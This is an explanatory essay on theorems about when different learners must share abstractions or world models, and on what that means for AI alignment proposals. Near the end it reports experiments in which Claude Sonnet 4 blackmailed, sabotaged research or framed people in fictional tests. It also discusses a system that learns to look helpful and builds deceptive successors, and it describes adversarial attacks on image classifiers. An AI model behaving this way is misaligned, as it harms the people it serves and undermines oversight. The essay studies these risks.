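Several theorems hold for learners with any inductive bias, as long as the learners meet stated conditions. Some show that two learners that make the same predictions must both contain certain information. Others show that the success of an *agent* (a learner that also acts) at a wide enough range of tasks reveals a model of its world. None assumes a preference for simple solutions, but a learner may need a suitable bias to meet the conditions.

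### Two learners with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X1 and X2, such as two patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Each learner explains its observations with a *latent variable*, a quantity in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Alice's might be the colour of the bicycle, and Bob's might be something with no name in any human language. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could in principle work out hers.

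They make two assumptions about both learners. *Agreement on observables* means that Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2. *Mediation* means that a learner's latent accounts for everything X1 and X2 have to do with each other. Once we know a latent Λ that mediates, seeing X1 tells us nothing more about X2:

P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

For example, the bias of a loaded die mediates between its rolls. Seeing one roll helps someone predict the next unless they already know the bias.

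These assumptions still allow very different latents, just as two networks with the same outputs can have different representations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore add a condition on Alice's latent called *redundancy*, which means that anyone can work out the latent's value from X1 alone or from X2 alone. The bicycle's colour is redundant if every patch shows some of the frame. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated regions, since either region gives nearly the same temperature and their other details are almost independent.

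Their main theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. To see why, suppose that M mediates between X1 and X2, and that we can compute R from either of them. Fix a value of M, and suppose that R could still be either red or blue. Then X1 has some chance of giving the answer red, and X2 has some chance of giving the answer blue. X1 and X2 are independent once M is fixed, so there is also some chance that both happen. But this is impossible, because the answers from X1 and X2 always agree. R can therefore have only one value for each value of M, so M determines R.

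This argument doesn't depend on why Bob chose his latent. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediating latent Bob might use determines it. Her latent is therefore the smallest possible mediator, since every other mediator contains at least the information in hers. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

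Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use all of X1 as his latent, which mediates because someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X2 by seeing X1 again. If Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, it must therefore be a function of X1. Bob could equally have used X2, so her latent must also be a function of X2. This makes it redundant, and since it also mediates by assumption, it is natural.

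### Shared bits and noisy copies

Take three fair coin tosses, S, A and B, each recorded as 0 or 1. Let X1 be the pair (S, A) and X2 the pair (S, B). S is a natural latent because we can read it from either pair, and once we know it, the remaining unknowns, A and B, are independent. The table shows some latents that Bob might use.

| Bob's latent | Does it mediate? | Does it determine S? | Does it determine A? |
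|---|---|---|---|
| S | Yes | Yes | No |
| S and A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S and B | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and B | No | No | Yes |

Every latent that mediates determines S, as the theorem requires. If Alice used S and A together as her latent, Bob's latent might not determine hers, because he might use S and B and ignore A.

Real observations are seldom this clean. Suppose instead that X1 and X2 are each a copy of S, and that each copy independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. S still mediates, because the errors are independent. But it is no longer exactly redundant, since someone who sees one copy remains uncertain about S by

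−0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits

No exact natural latent exists in this case. All four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur, so the only quantity that can always be determined from either copy alone is a constant, and a constant doesn't explain why the copies usually match. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value.

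The theorem has an approximate version for such cases. If Bob's latent fails to mediate by at most *m* bits (measured by KL divergence), and each observation alone leaves at most *r* bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about hers. For the noisy copies, *m* is 0 and *r* is 0.47, so the limit is 0.94 bits. This guarantees almost nothing, because S has only one bit of uncertainty in total. If Bob used X1 as his latent, it would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about S, half the limit.

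Larger observations lower the limit considerably. If X1 and X2 each contained eleven noisy copies of S, either batch would leave about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about S, and the limit would fall to 0.003 bits. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses came up heads, and then does the same with another 1,000. Either batch predicts the majority in the other to within about 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias must determine the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

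Redundancy excludes some abstractions that people find natural. A reader of a review of Wentworth's earlier work asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three things, but nobody could discover "three" by examining the bottle alone. We could look for it across many collections of three things, but the example suggests that natural latents don't cover every concept that different learners might share.

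### What the theorem leaves to the learner

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, and Wolpert's theorem implies that data alone may not make their predictions agree. If both learners have observed X1 and X2 together thousands of times, almost any sensible learner will get the probabilities about right. But if X2 is something neither has seen, such as the colour of an emerald in 2031, they will agree only if their biases are similar.

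Small differences between the learners' predictions weaken the guarantee only slightly. A rule in the appendix of *Natural Latents* implies that if Alice's predictions differ from Bob's by a KL divergence of *d* bits, the limit on her uncertainty rises by at most *d*. Nielsen and colleagues, by contrast, found that representations can differ greatly even when the divergence is tiny. The theorem tolerates disagreement better because it guarantees much less, only that one variable can be recovered from Bob's latent. It does not constrain the rest of his representation.

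Bob might also use latents that don't mediate. In the example with three coins, he could use A and B as his latents and add the rule that the first entries of X1 and X2 always match. His predictions would be perfect, but neither latent would tell Alice anything about S. If Bob predicts X2 after seeing X1, his complete internal state in between must carry the relevant information from one to the other, so that state mediates and S must be somewhere in it. This applies only to the complete state. A single layer of a network may not mediate if other information bypasses it.

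Wentworth and Lorell suggest why learners might use natural latents anyway. A learner that must pass information through a narrow channel would benefit from using the smallest mediator. A learner whose inputs sometimes fail would benefit from tracking whatever it can recover from any one of them. These are expectations, not theorems, and both depend on pressures that some learners might not face.

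Even when Bob's latent determines Alice's, computing hers from his may be too difficult. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's earlier theorems and pointed out that they cover the amount of information but not how a learner encodes it. Their example was a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob encrypts a long S, for example, his latent determines S and the theorem holds, but Alice can't recover S without the key. Wentworth agreed and said encoding had become the main subject of his work.

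### How to split the world in two

Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide their observations into X1 and X2. Chan, Lang and Jenner had already objected that all of Wentworth's definitions depend on a choice like this. Their example was two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. If the observations are the two positions, we can infer the side from either one. But physicists often describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and we can't infer anything about the side from the distance.

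The difference can be as large as possible. Suppose the centre of mass of two particles is at +5 or −5, and the particles are 1 unit on either side of it, in either order. The four possible arrangements, (6, 4), (4, 6), (−4, −6) and (−6, −4), are equally likely. Each particle's position determines the other's, so the natural latent is the complete arrangement, which is two bits. If the observations are instead the centre of mass and the signed distance from one particle to the other, they are independent, and the only natural latent is a constant. Both descriptions contain the same facts with the same probabilities.

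Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it into variables. Nobody has reason to use variables that blend the states of five distant patches of space, and an evolving creature's senses won't blend them by default. Learners can still describe each patch differently, as when Alice gives its temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit, but this doesn't affect mediation or redundancy, which depend only on which information the patch contains.

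The reviewers doubted that every reasonable description respects this limit. Physicists routinely describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, yet each of these variables depends on all the particles. A series of steps that each mix only a few neighbouring variables can also end up mixing a great many. However, a physicist who commented on the exchange said that researchers trying to define the branches of a quantum wavefunction face the same difficulty, and that several of them also rely on locality in space to choose the variables.

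Locality is a good answer for learners whose senses sample the world patch by patch. A physicist who uses a centre of mass usually started by measuring positions and can go back to them. But locality doesn't determine where one patch ends and the next begins. Imagine four cells in a row that contain A, S, S and B. If Alice compares the left half with the right half, S is the natural latent. If Bob compares the middle two cells with the outer two, he finds nothing in common, although comparing a region with its surroundings seems reasonable. The choice matters less when many patches contain the same information. If all four cells contained a copy of S, every split would reveal it, which is why almost any division of a gas gives the same temperature. The theorem is therefore most useful for quantities like temperature, and less useful for concepts that appear only when a learner divides the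 scene in a particular way.

### Competence after a change in the world

Another kind of guarantee is based on what an agent can do and assumes nothing about its latents. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent whose score depends on its decision and on the state of its environment. The agent's *regret* is how far its average score falls short of the best possible. They ask what an agent must know to keep its regret low after someone interferes with the environment.

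Suppose that an agent decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. It scores 1 if it carries one on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. We want to find out how likely it thinks rain is, but can only observe its actions. We tell it that a machine will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the ordinary chance of rain is *p*, the chance is now *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and the best agent carries the umbrella once this exceeds one half. If it starts to do so when *q* reaches 0.375, we can infer that *p* is 0.2. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 might switch when the chance of rain is anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, so if it switched at the same *q*, we could infer only that *p* lies between 0.12 and 0.28.

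The same method can uncover causes. We could force the air pressure to a fixed value and find the switching point again. If it moves, pressure affects rain. Richens and Everitt prove that an observer can combine such tests to reconstruct the whole network of causes behind the score, including causes that the agent never observes. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has no regret. If the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be lost. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can keep its regret low.

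The conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with every intervention that changes a variable without consulting the others, and with every random mixture of such interventions. The observer must know how the agent is scored. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the reconstruction can fail in rare, finely tuned cases. Richens and Everitt also assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its score, as carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed this last restriction. (Their "mediation" means that actions change the environment, and has nothing to do with latents.)

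The theorem does not explain how an agent becomes competent enough to meet its condition. A table of how often a disease and a symptom occur together usually fits both the theory that the disease causes the symptom and the reverse theory. An agent trained only on that table could handle interventions on both the disease and the symptom only if its bias happened to favour the right theory. Any agent that meets the theorem's condition must therefore have had richer data or a bias that suited the world.

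### Competence at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the *depth* of the goal. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. It must also be deterministic, meaning that it always acts the same way in the same situation.

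An observer can then recover the probability of any transition by offering the agent a choice of two goals. Imagine a button that turns on a lamp 30% of the time. The agent has to press it 100 times, and it succeeds either by lighting the lamp at most *k* times or by lighting it more than *k* times. Its first action commits it to one of these. A good agent will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is small and "at most *k*" when *k* is large. It changes over at around 30, which reveals the lamp's probability. Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with true probability *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most

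√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition happens half of the time and the agent always does as well as the best one, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 501. Even a rather poor agent must therefore know its environment well if it can pursue very long goals. Rare transitions are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the limit at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability, so the agent needn't know about it.

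Two agents that both meet the condition must also agree with each other. If each one's estimate is within 0.1 of the truth, the two estimates are within 0.2 of each other, whatever the agents' designs or training. Competence alone therefore guarantees convergence, but only for agents that plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent may be perfect at goals it has to reach in a single step without its choices setting any useful limit on the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is more likely to work, not how likely.

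An agent that acts at random reveals less. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, but only if δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two goals by tossing a coin would still succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. These goals offer only two alternative sequences instead of the huge number combined in the original goals, and the error shrinks faster for long goals.

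The result also holds when the agent can't see the state it is in, even if all states look the same to it. The goals still refer to the true states, so assuming that the agent is good at them amounts to assuming that it knows about those states, including differences it could hardly learn about because it never observes them. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be perfect at them without knowing the underlying world. A guarantee that two learners with different senses share knowledge therefore depends on whether they are competent at goals stated in the same terms.

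### The same information in different forms

Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows a world model can be recovered from the agent's policy (the rule that determines what it does), but not how the agent uses that model. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. The point where the entries change from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" would mark the lamp's probability, but no part of the table would represent the probability itself. Another agent might store the number 0.3 and calculate from it. An observer could recover the same model from both agents, although they have almost nothing in common internally.

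The theorem also takes the states as given. Its transition probabilities and goals are both defined over those states, so the result still depends on which variables describe them. Harwood's players A and B could each be perfect at every goal about their own regions of the board without using the other's concepts. If each had to be competent at goals about individual squares, both would have to know how every square behaves, but they could still group the squares differently.

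How much an agent has to know depends on what it must be ready for. Suppose two things in the environment always change together because one causes the other. An agent that pursues goals in a fixed environment needn't know which is the cause, but one that has to cope with interventions must. Actual agents are also good at some goals and bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested agents that failed completely at some goals, in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error of the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to pursue longer goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) also considers agents whose abilities vary across goals, and gives a separate guarantee for each transition. It uses goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone, so an agent can show that it knows one part of the world without being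 tested on the rest.

An agent with fixed habits may need a far simpler model than the world seems to require. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with a hidden bit and a slightly unreliable sensor. One action resets the bit at random and the other leaves it alone, and the agent gets another reading after either one. An agent that could leave the bit alone indefinitely could keep collecting readings of it and reach any of infinitely many degrees of confidence, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But if the agent always resets the bit after at most three readings, only a few degrees of confidence occur, and a small finite model predicts everything that happens.

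Both models are correct and as small as possible for their purposes. The small one covers what this agent will encounter, and the infinite one also covers what would happen if the agent acted differently. Baltieri and colleagues point out that a compact representation found in a trained agent may therefore model the agent's interaction with its environment rather than the environment itself. Two learners in the same world could then have different minimal models because they behave differently.

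### Is there a smallest model that all learners share?

Convergence would be easier to guarantee if every correct model of an environment contained the same smallest model, as every mediator contains the natural latent. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks when this is true. A *transducer* is a machine with hidden states that takes in actions and produces outputs with certain probabilities. Two transducers can behave identically but have different hidden states. One *reduces* to the other if merging some of its states gives the other, with the same probabilities at each step. For example, a four-state machine that alternates between 0 and 1 can be reduced to the two states it needs by merging its states in pairs.

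Ordinary transducers with the same behaviour don't always reduce to a single smallest machine. Earlier research had found behaviours with several minimal machines that don't reduce to one another. Cifuentes shows that allowing errors doesn't solve the problem. Errors are measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is so permissive that any reduction counts, and one quite simple behaviour has no machine to which all the others reduce with any error below 1. Learners that can use any ordinary transducer could therefore behave identically without having a common core of this kind.

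The guarantee returns if the machines are restricted to *linear* transducers, in which the state is a list of numbers and each step multiplies it by a matrix whose entries may be negative. All the smallest linear transducers for a given behaviour are the same up to an invertible linear map. Cifuentes proves an approximate version of this for similar behaviours. If the smallest linear transducer for one behaviour is finite, and a second behaviour is close enough to the first, then the second's smallest transducer reduces to the first's with an error proportional to the difference between the behaviours. The constant of proportionality depends on the behaviour and may be large. The result also covers only the smallest machines. If a learner has a larger one, the reduction might magnify the error, with no general limit on how much.

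*Predictive* transducers are another class with a unique smallest machine. Their states hold no information about the future beyond what the history of actions and outputs already provides. In this class, however, similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar machines. Cifuentes gives a series of behaviours that come closer and closer to a target, but whose smallest predictive machines never reduce to the target's with an error below one half. The differences appear only after extremely unlikely histories, which hardly affect the overall probabilities but still need their own states. The guarantee does hold if the two behaviours must give similar predictions after every possible history, however unlikely. Two learners with ordinary training data can't be expected to meet that requirement, since neither will have seen most of the unlikely histories.

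Whether a common smallest model exists thus depends partly on a fact about the learners, namely what kind of machine they are. Cifuentes suspects that neural networks favour linear transducers, because the networks' internal values are already lists of numbers. Experiments have found structures like the states of predictive transducers inside standard language models, but nobody has yet found a linear transducer in one.

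## Which learners must a safety argument cover?

Theorems about what learners must share apply only to certain learners, such as agents that can pursue long goals, so a safety argument that relies on convergence must also specify which learners it covers. Wentworth's hypothesis refers only to "a wide variety" of them. In *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked him which class of agents he meant. Wentworth answered that his mathematics didn't address this yet. He and others have based proposals for safe AI on the hypothesis, and these proposals need it to hold for very different classes of learners.

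### Redirecting one network's search

The proposal in Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) needs to cover the smallest class of learners. It assumes that an AI system has an internal concept of what its makers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends, and that training has given it a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal and would work just as well with a different goal. Researchers would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept.

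Researchers would then no longer have to hope that training had produced the right goal, but they would still have to choose a good one. Wentworth expects they would have to express the target in the network's own concepts, since the network may have no single concept for it. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target would be disastrous.

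The learner class for this proposal consists of people and one trained network. Other networks don't need to have the concept, since researchers can examine this one. The length of the target when written in the network's concepts matters because each choice of concept is a chance to go wrong. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, while a target that combines fifty of them takes about 1,000. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) accordingly argues that specifying a target takes less work as a network's representations come closer to human ones. *Convergence of abstractions* adds that the approach would be easier if the environment determined the abstractions, but calls it far from a sufficient plan for a safe superintelligence.

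### Learning values by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers what might happen if nobody rewired the network. The network first learns to predict a large body of data. Any model that predicts people well enough must contain their values, but possibly in a form nobody could use. A simulation of every molecule in a person, for example, would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where to find them. Wentworth expects real networks to store values more simply, because they can't track every molecule and they already represent concepts like "tree" with a single neuron or direction. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple embedding of human values.

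Engineers then train the network on feedback about what people want. Raters make mistakes, so the network could learn either what people value or what raters approve of. Wentworth hopes the feedback is good enough to point towards values but too noisy to reveal how the raters work. The network would then do best by using the concept of values it already has. He concedes that there may be no level of noise that achieves both. If the network has the embedding, he put the chance of success at this stage at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it has the embedding gives 7–14%, and his estimate for the whole path was about 10%.

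He gave perhaps half that for the long run, because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors, and errors could grow along the way. A system that has learned to look helpful instead of being helpful would design a successor that is even better at looking helpful. Anyone who hands decisions to AI systems therefore relies on a much larger class of learners than someone who uses a single network.

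| Safety argument | Learners that must share the concept | Where the concept must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a network's search | People and one trained network | Wherever that network's search can lead |
| Alignment by default | People and networks that learn from human data | At first, in situations like those in training |
| Handing over decisions | People, current systems and their successors | Wherever strong optimization can lead |

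### Wentworth's difference from Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement to natural abstractions. As he understands Yudkowsky, an AI system's *ontology*, the set of concepts it uses to divide up the world, will be alien to ours wherever it matters. In the extreme case, a faithful translation of "human" into the system's concepts would be too long to fit inside the system. A system that cared about keeping humans around would then care about its own nearest concept, and might replace us with something else that fit the concept but needed fewer resources. Wentworth calls this case oversimplified. He understands Yudkowsky to think that the translation would fit but be long, so engineers would need great precision to instil it. Wentworth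 himself expects that most human concepts have a faithful translation that isn't especially long. He gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this, and if so, he finds a 99% probability of doom reasonable.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that his view depends on the concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects less agreement on concepts that concern actions, and much less on *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the learner's own internals. For example, an AI system might have nothing like effort and so no concept of "easy to understand". It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He considers human values heavily reflective.

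Another commenter answered that anything that predicts people has to model their internals, so it should represent their values fairly explicitly. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to have some concept of human values, even though those values depend on facts about us. But the commenter saw little reason for the system's own goals to resemble them. Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give a system an intended goal, even one it has a concept for. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. Convergence would therefore help researchers find a concept of human values in a network, but it wouldn't make the network act on that concept.

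### A definition that names the learners

Claims of naturalness are easier to compare when we state what they depend on. An abstraction *A* is *natural for learner class L in environment E* if every capable learner in *L* that learns in *E* develops internal states from which a short, fast translation recovers *A* accurately enough in the situations that arise in *E*.

Anyone using the definition has to set numerical thresholds for "short", "fast" and "accurately enough", and may want to replace "every" with "99% of". Whether a variable is natural also depends on the environment, not just the class of learners. In a gas at equilibrium, temperature is natural for nearly any learner that observes large regions. In a shock wave, where the molecules have not yet reached equilibrium, a region may have no single temperature for those learners to converge on.

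The definition doesn't include a reason why the learners agree. None is needed if every learner in the class has been tested, but extending the claim to untested learners requires one. There are at least four possible reasons, and they cover different classes of learners.

An argument from **redundancy in shared data** covers learners of any design. If many separate parts of the data reveal a quantity, learners that make the same predictions must hold that information in any latents that mediate between the parts. However, the theorem doesn't limit how long or slow the translation may be. The data may also contain several such quantities. For example, thousands of conversations reveal both what people value and what they say they value, and redundancy gives no reason for a system to pursue one rather than the other.

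An argument from **necessity for competence** covers every learner that succeeds at a given range of tasks. A system can't negotiate well without some model of what the other side wants. But a good con artist has such a model too, so competence ensures only that the knowledge is there, and not necessarily in a convenient form. Wentworth pointed out on the AXRP podcast that an optimal system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, so that everything in between looked like noise. He still expects natural abstractions because training also favours solutions that keep working when the data or the network's parameters change slightly, but that is an assumption about the learners.

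An argument based on **a large saving in description length** covers learners that prefer short descriptions and whose languages are not too far apart. If switching between any two languages in the class changes the length of a description by at most 20 bits, an abstraction that saves one learner 1,000 bits saves every other learner at least 960. This is because the switch can lengthen the description that uses the abstraction by at most 20 bits and shorten the one that doesn't by at most 20. An abstraction that saves one learner only 5 bits could make another learner's description 35 bits longer, and that learner would have no reason to use it. The invariance theorem guarantees some limit for any two universal languages, but in a wide class it may be far more than 20 bits.

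The saving from an abstraction can grow with experience, while the difference between languages stays fixed. An abstraction that saves half a bit per observation saves 1,000 bits after 2,000 observations. This favors convergence on concepts in constant use, such as "solid object". But a learner also chooses between similar abstractions, whose savings may be almost equal. Suppose that "what people value" and "what people say they value" differ in one conversation in 10,000, and that the right concept saves 3 bits each time. After 100,000 conversations it is only 30 bits ahead, and a change of language could still put the other concept ahead. Learners in this class would all have some concept of human values, but they could differ on what it includes.

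**A bias shared by construction** covers learners that engineers have built alike. It is the easiest of the four to secure because engineers control the design, but it gives no reason to expect agreement from a system designed differently.

### Abstractions that converge as bodies do

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that the evidence for convergence supports anything as strong as Wentworth's hypothesis. His *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that abstractions converge the way body shapes do in evolution, as when sharks and dolphins separately evolved a streamlined shape. In this account, learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, try to do similar things, and have a limited range of solutions.

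Biologists pair convergence with *contingency*, the dependence of one feature on another that might never have evolved. The shark's shape requires a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks. Kulveit asks what abstractions are contingent on in the same way. They might depend on a learner's architecture, or on its development, since higher-level abstractions probably depend on which lower-level ones the learner already has.

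Kulveit thinks some pressures on learners are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so every physical learner benefits from compressing what it knows. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few variables, such as position and momentum, are often enough. He therefore expects animals, people, vision networks and even video compression software to treat the world as containing bodies in space.

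Other conditions are more local. Human models of the world centre on scales of about a metre, a second and a kilogram, and they depend on human senses and language. Kulveit expects aliens in our universe to discover arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. If they lived at our scale and acted in similar surroundings, he would also expect them to form concepts similar to liquids, containers and tools. He would expect more convergence on apples, money and promises if they studied Earth or learned from human data. In the definition, *L* and *E* have to narrow as the concept becomes more specific.

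Kulveit accepts that learners converge, but not that this automatically shows their abstractions lie mostly in the world's structure. He treats natural latents as one important source of convergence. Natural latents do not determine which abstractions a particular learner will use, or whether those abstractions would persist if its architecture, objective or optimization pressure changed. His hypothesis claims less than Wentworth's, and agreement between similar learners supports both equally well.

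The difference matters most to Kulveit for moral concepts. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 has led some people to think that training can find a general and possibly natural abstraction of "good". If it can, handing decisions to AI systems becomes more attractive, and keeping control could be risky because people might retrain good systems to serve narrower goals. But if learners converge on the concept only when their training is similar, a model's version could match ours in a great many cases and still fail once important decisions depend on it. Further reinforcement learning, or letting the model refine its own values, might then widen the gap. Kulveit writes that he doesn't know which is true.

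One commenter objected that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use little time and space, are close to universal. The commenter wrote that if learners had to share more than that, the hypothesis would lose the strength that made it interesting. This is a reasonable defence of abstractions like "solid object", which save every learner a great deal of time and space. It is weaker for concepts with close rivals, because a universal pressure to compress doesn't determine which of two compressions of nearly equal length a learner will use. The same commenter guessed that the human concept of "good" is not natural. Another suggested that it is convergent for intelligent primates that cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members, and that intelligent social insects might not share it. A third replied that moral instincts and moral concepts are separate, since people understand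 both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

### Turning a cloud into a mountain

Kulveit's main example comes from computer vision. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although people barely notice the change. Kulveit takes such images to show that a network's concept of an apple matches ours on natural pictures but differs from ours on pictures slightly altered to fool the network.

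Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to close this gap by changing the network's input. People see an object from many distances and with constantly moving eyes, whereas an ordinary classifier gets one sharp image. The researchers gave their network four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 × 32 pixels down to 4 × 4, and added random noise and small shifts. They also combined predictions from many layers so that no single layer dominated.

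Attacks on the multi-resolution network produced changes that people could understand. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack drew a dark contour and reused the cloud's white as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the animal green and spiky. Kulveit concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but that this depends on an architecture that handles several scales.

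The evidence for this is weaker than it first appeared. For the cloud and the elephant, Fort and Lakshminarayanan let each pixel value change by up to 128 steps out of 255, sixteen times the standard limit of 8. They reported that, within the standard limit, their best networks without special training against attacks correctly labelled about 72% of attacked images in a dataset with ten classes and 48% in one with a hundred. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the attacks in that test had been too weak, because the network's randomness and its way of combining layers had hidden which direction an attack should take. Zhang and colleagues designed attacks against a version that averaged its layers, then used the resulting images on the original. For networks trained with the published code, accuracy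 on attacked images fell from 62% to 11% with ten classes and from 48% to 14% with a hundred.

Those are corrected figures. The first version of the evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but its code let the changes add up over 20 rounds, to as much as 160 steps. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) documented the error and gave a preliminary accuracy of over 20% for a stronger network with a hundred classes. Fort had also shown a lecture audience two successfully attacked images with a short list of labels. Most people made the same mistakes as the network, taking a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. Zhang and colleagues also found some readable changes of this kind, but others looked meaningless, and they warn that readable changes are not a reliable sign of robustness.

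The case still supports Kulveit's view that details of a visual concept depend on the learner's design, since a different design made some of the network's errors look more human. It doesn't show that sensitivity to scale caused this change, because the researchers added noise and shifts at the same time. The case strengthens his more general worry, because even a network whose mistakes looked human disagreed with people on most images after a determined attack.

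In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort argues that ordinary tests can't rule out such disagreements. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures. If a network misread only one in a trillion, random testing would practically never find an error, but there would be about 10⁷³⁸⁶ errors for an attacker to look for. Fort adds that an image altered to fool one network often fools a completely different one, while people still see the original image. Networks must therefore share something that people lack, either a bias or a sensitivity to faint regularities that people ignore. All three safety arguments need networks to converge with people, and convergence among networks doesn't guarantee that.

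### Does it matter where the agreement comes from?

A shared bias is enough for a safety argument that covers only a fixed and known class of learners. Researchers who want to redirect one network only have to find out whether that network has the concept, not whether a squid or an alien would have it too. They don't need to prove that the concept comes from the world, which would be much harder. They may even prefer a bias to a regularity in the world, because they can build the bias into the next version.

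Experiments at Anthropic show how far trained values can carry over within such a class. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases, and in 15% after training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant only advised people about their own dilemmas, reduced misbehavior equally well and gave the best overall result on a broader audit.

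Advising others is very different from acting alone under pressure, so the training seems to have taught something fairly general. But Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more often in one of the dilemmas when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was partly tied to a character. Kutasov and colleagues also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test, and they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. These results also don't show whether learners outside the Claude family would form the same concept of good behaviour.

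Learner bias can change even within one family of models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained language models on documents that discussed a specification of their intended behaviour before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. A developer who relies on shared bias therefore has to track much more than the architecture.

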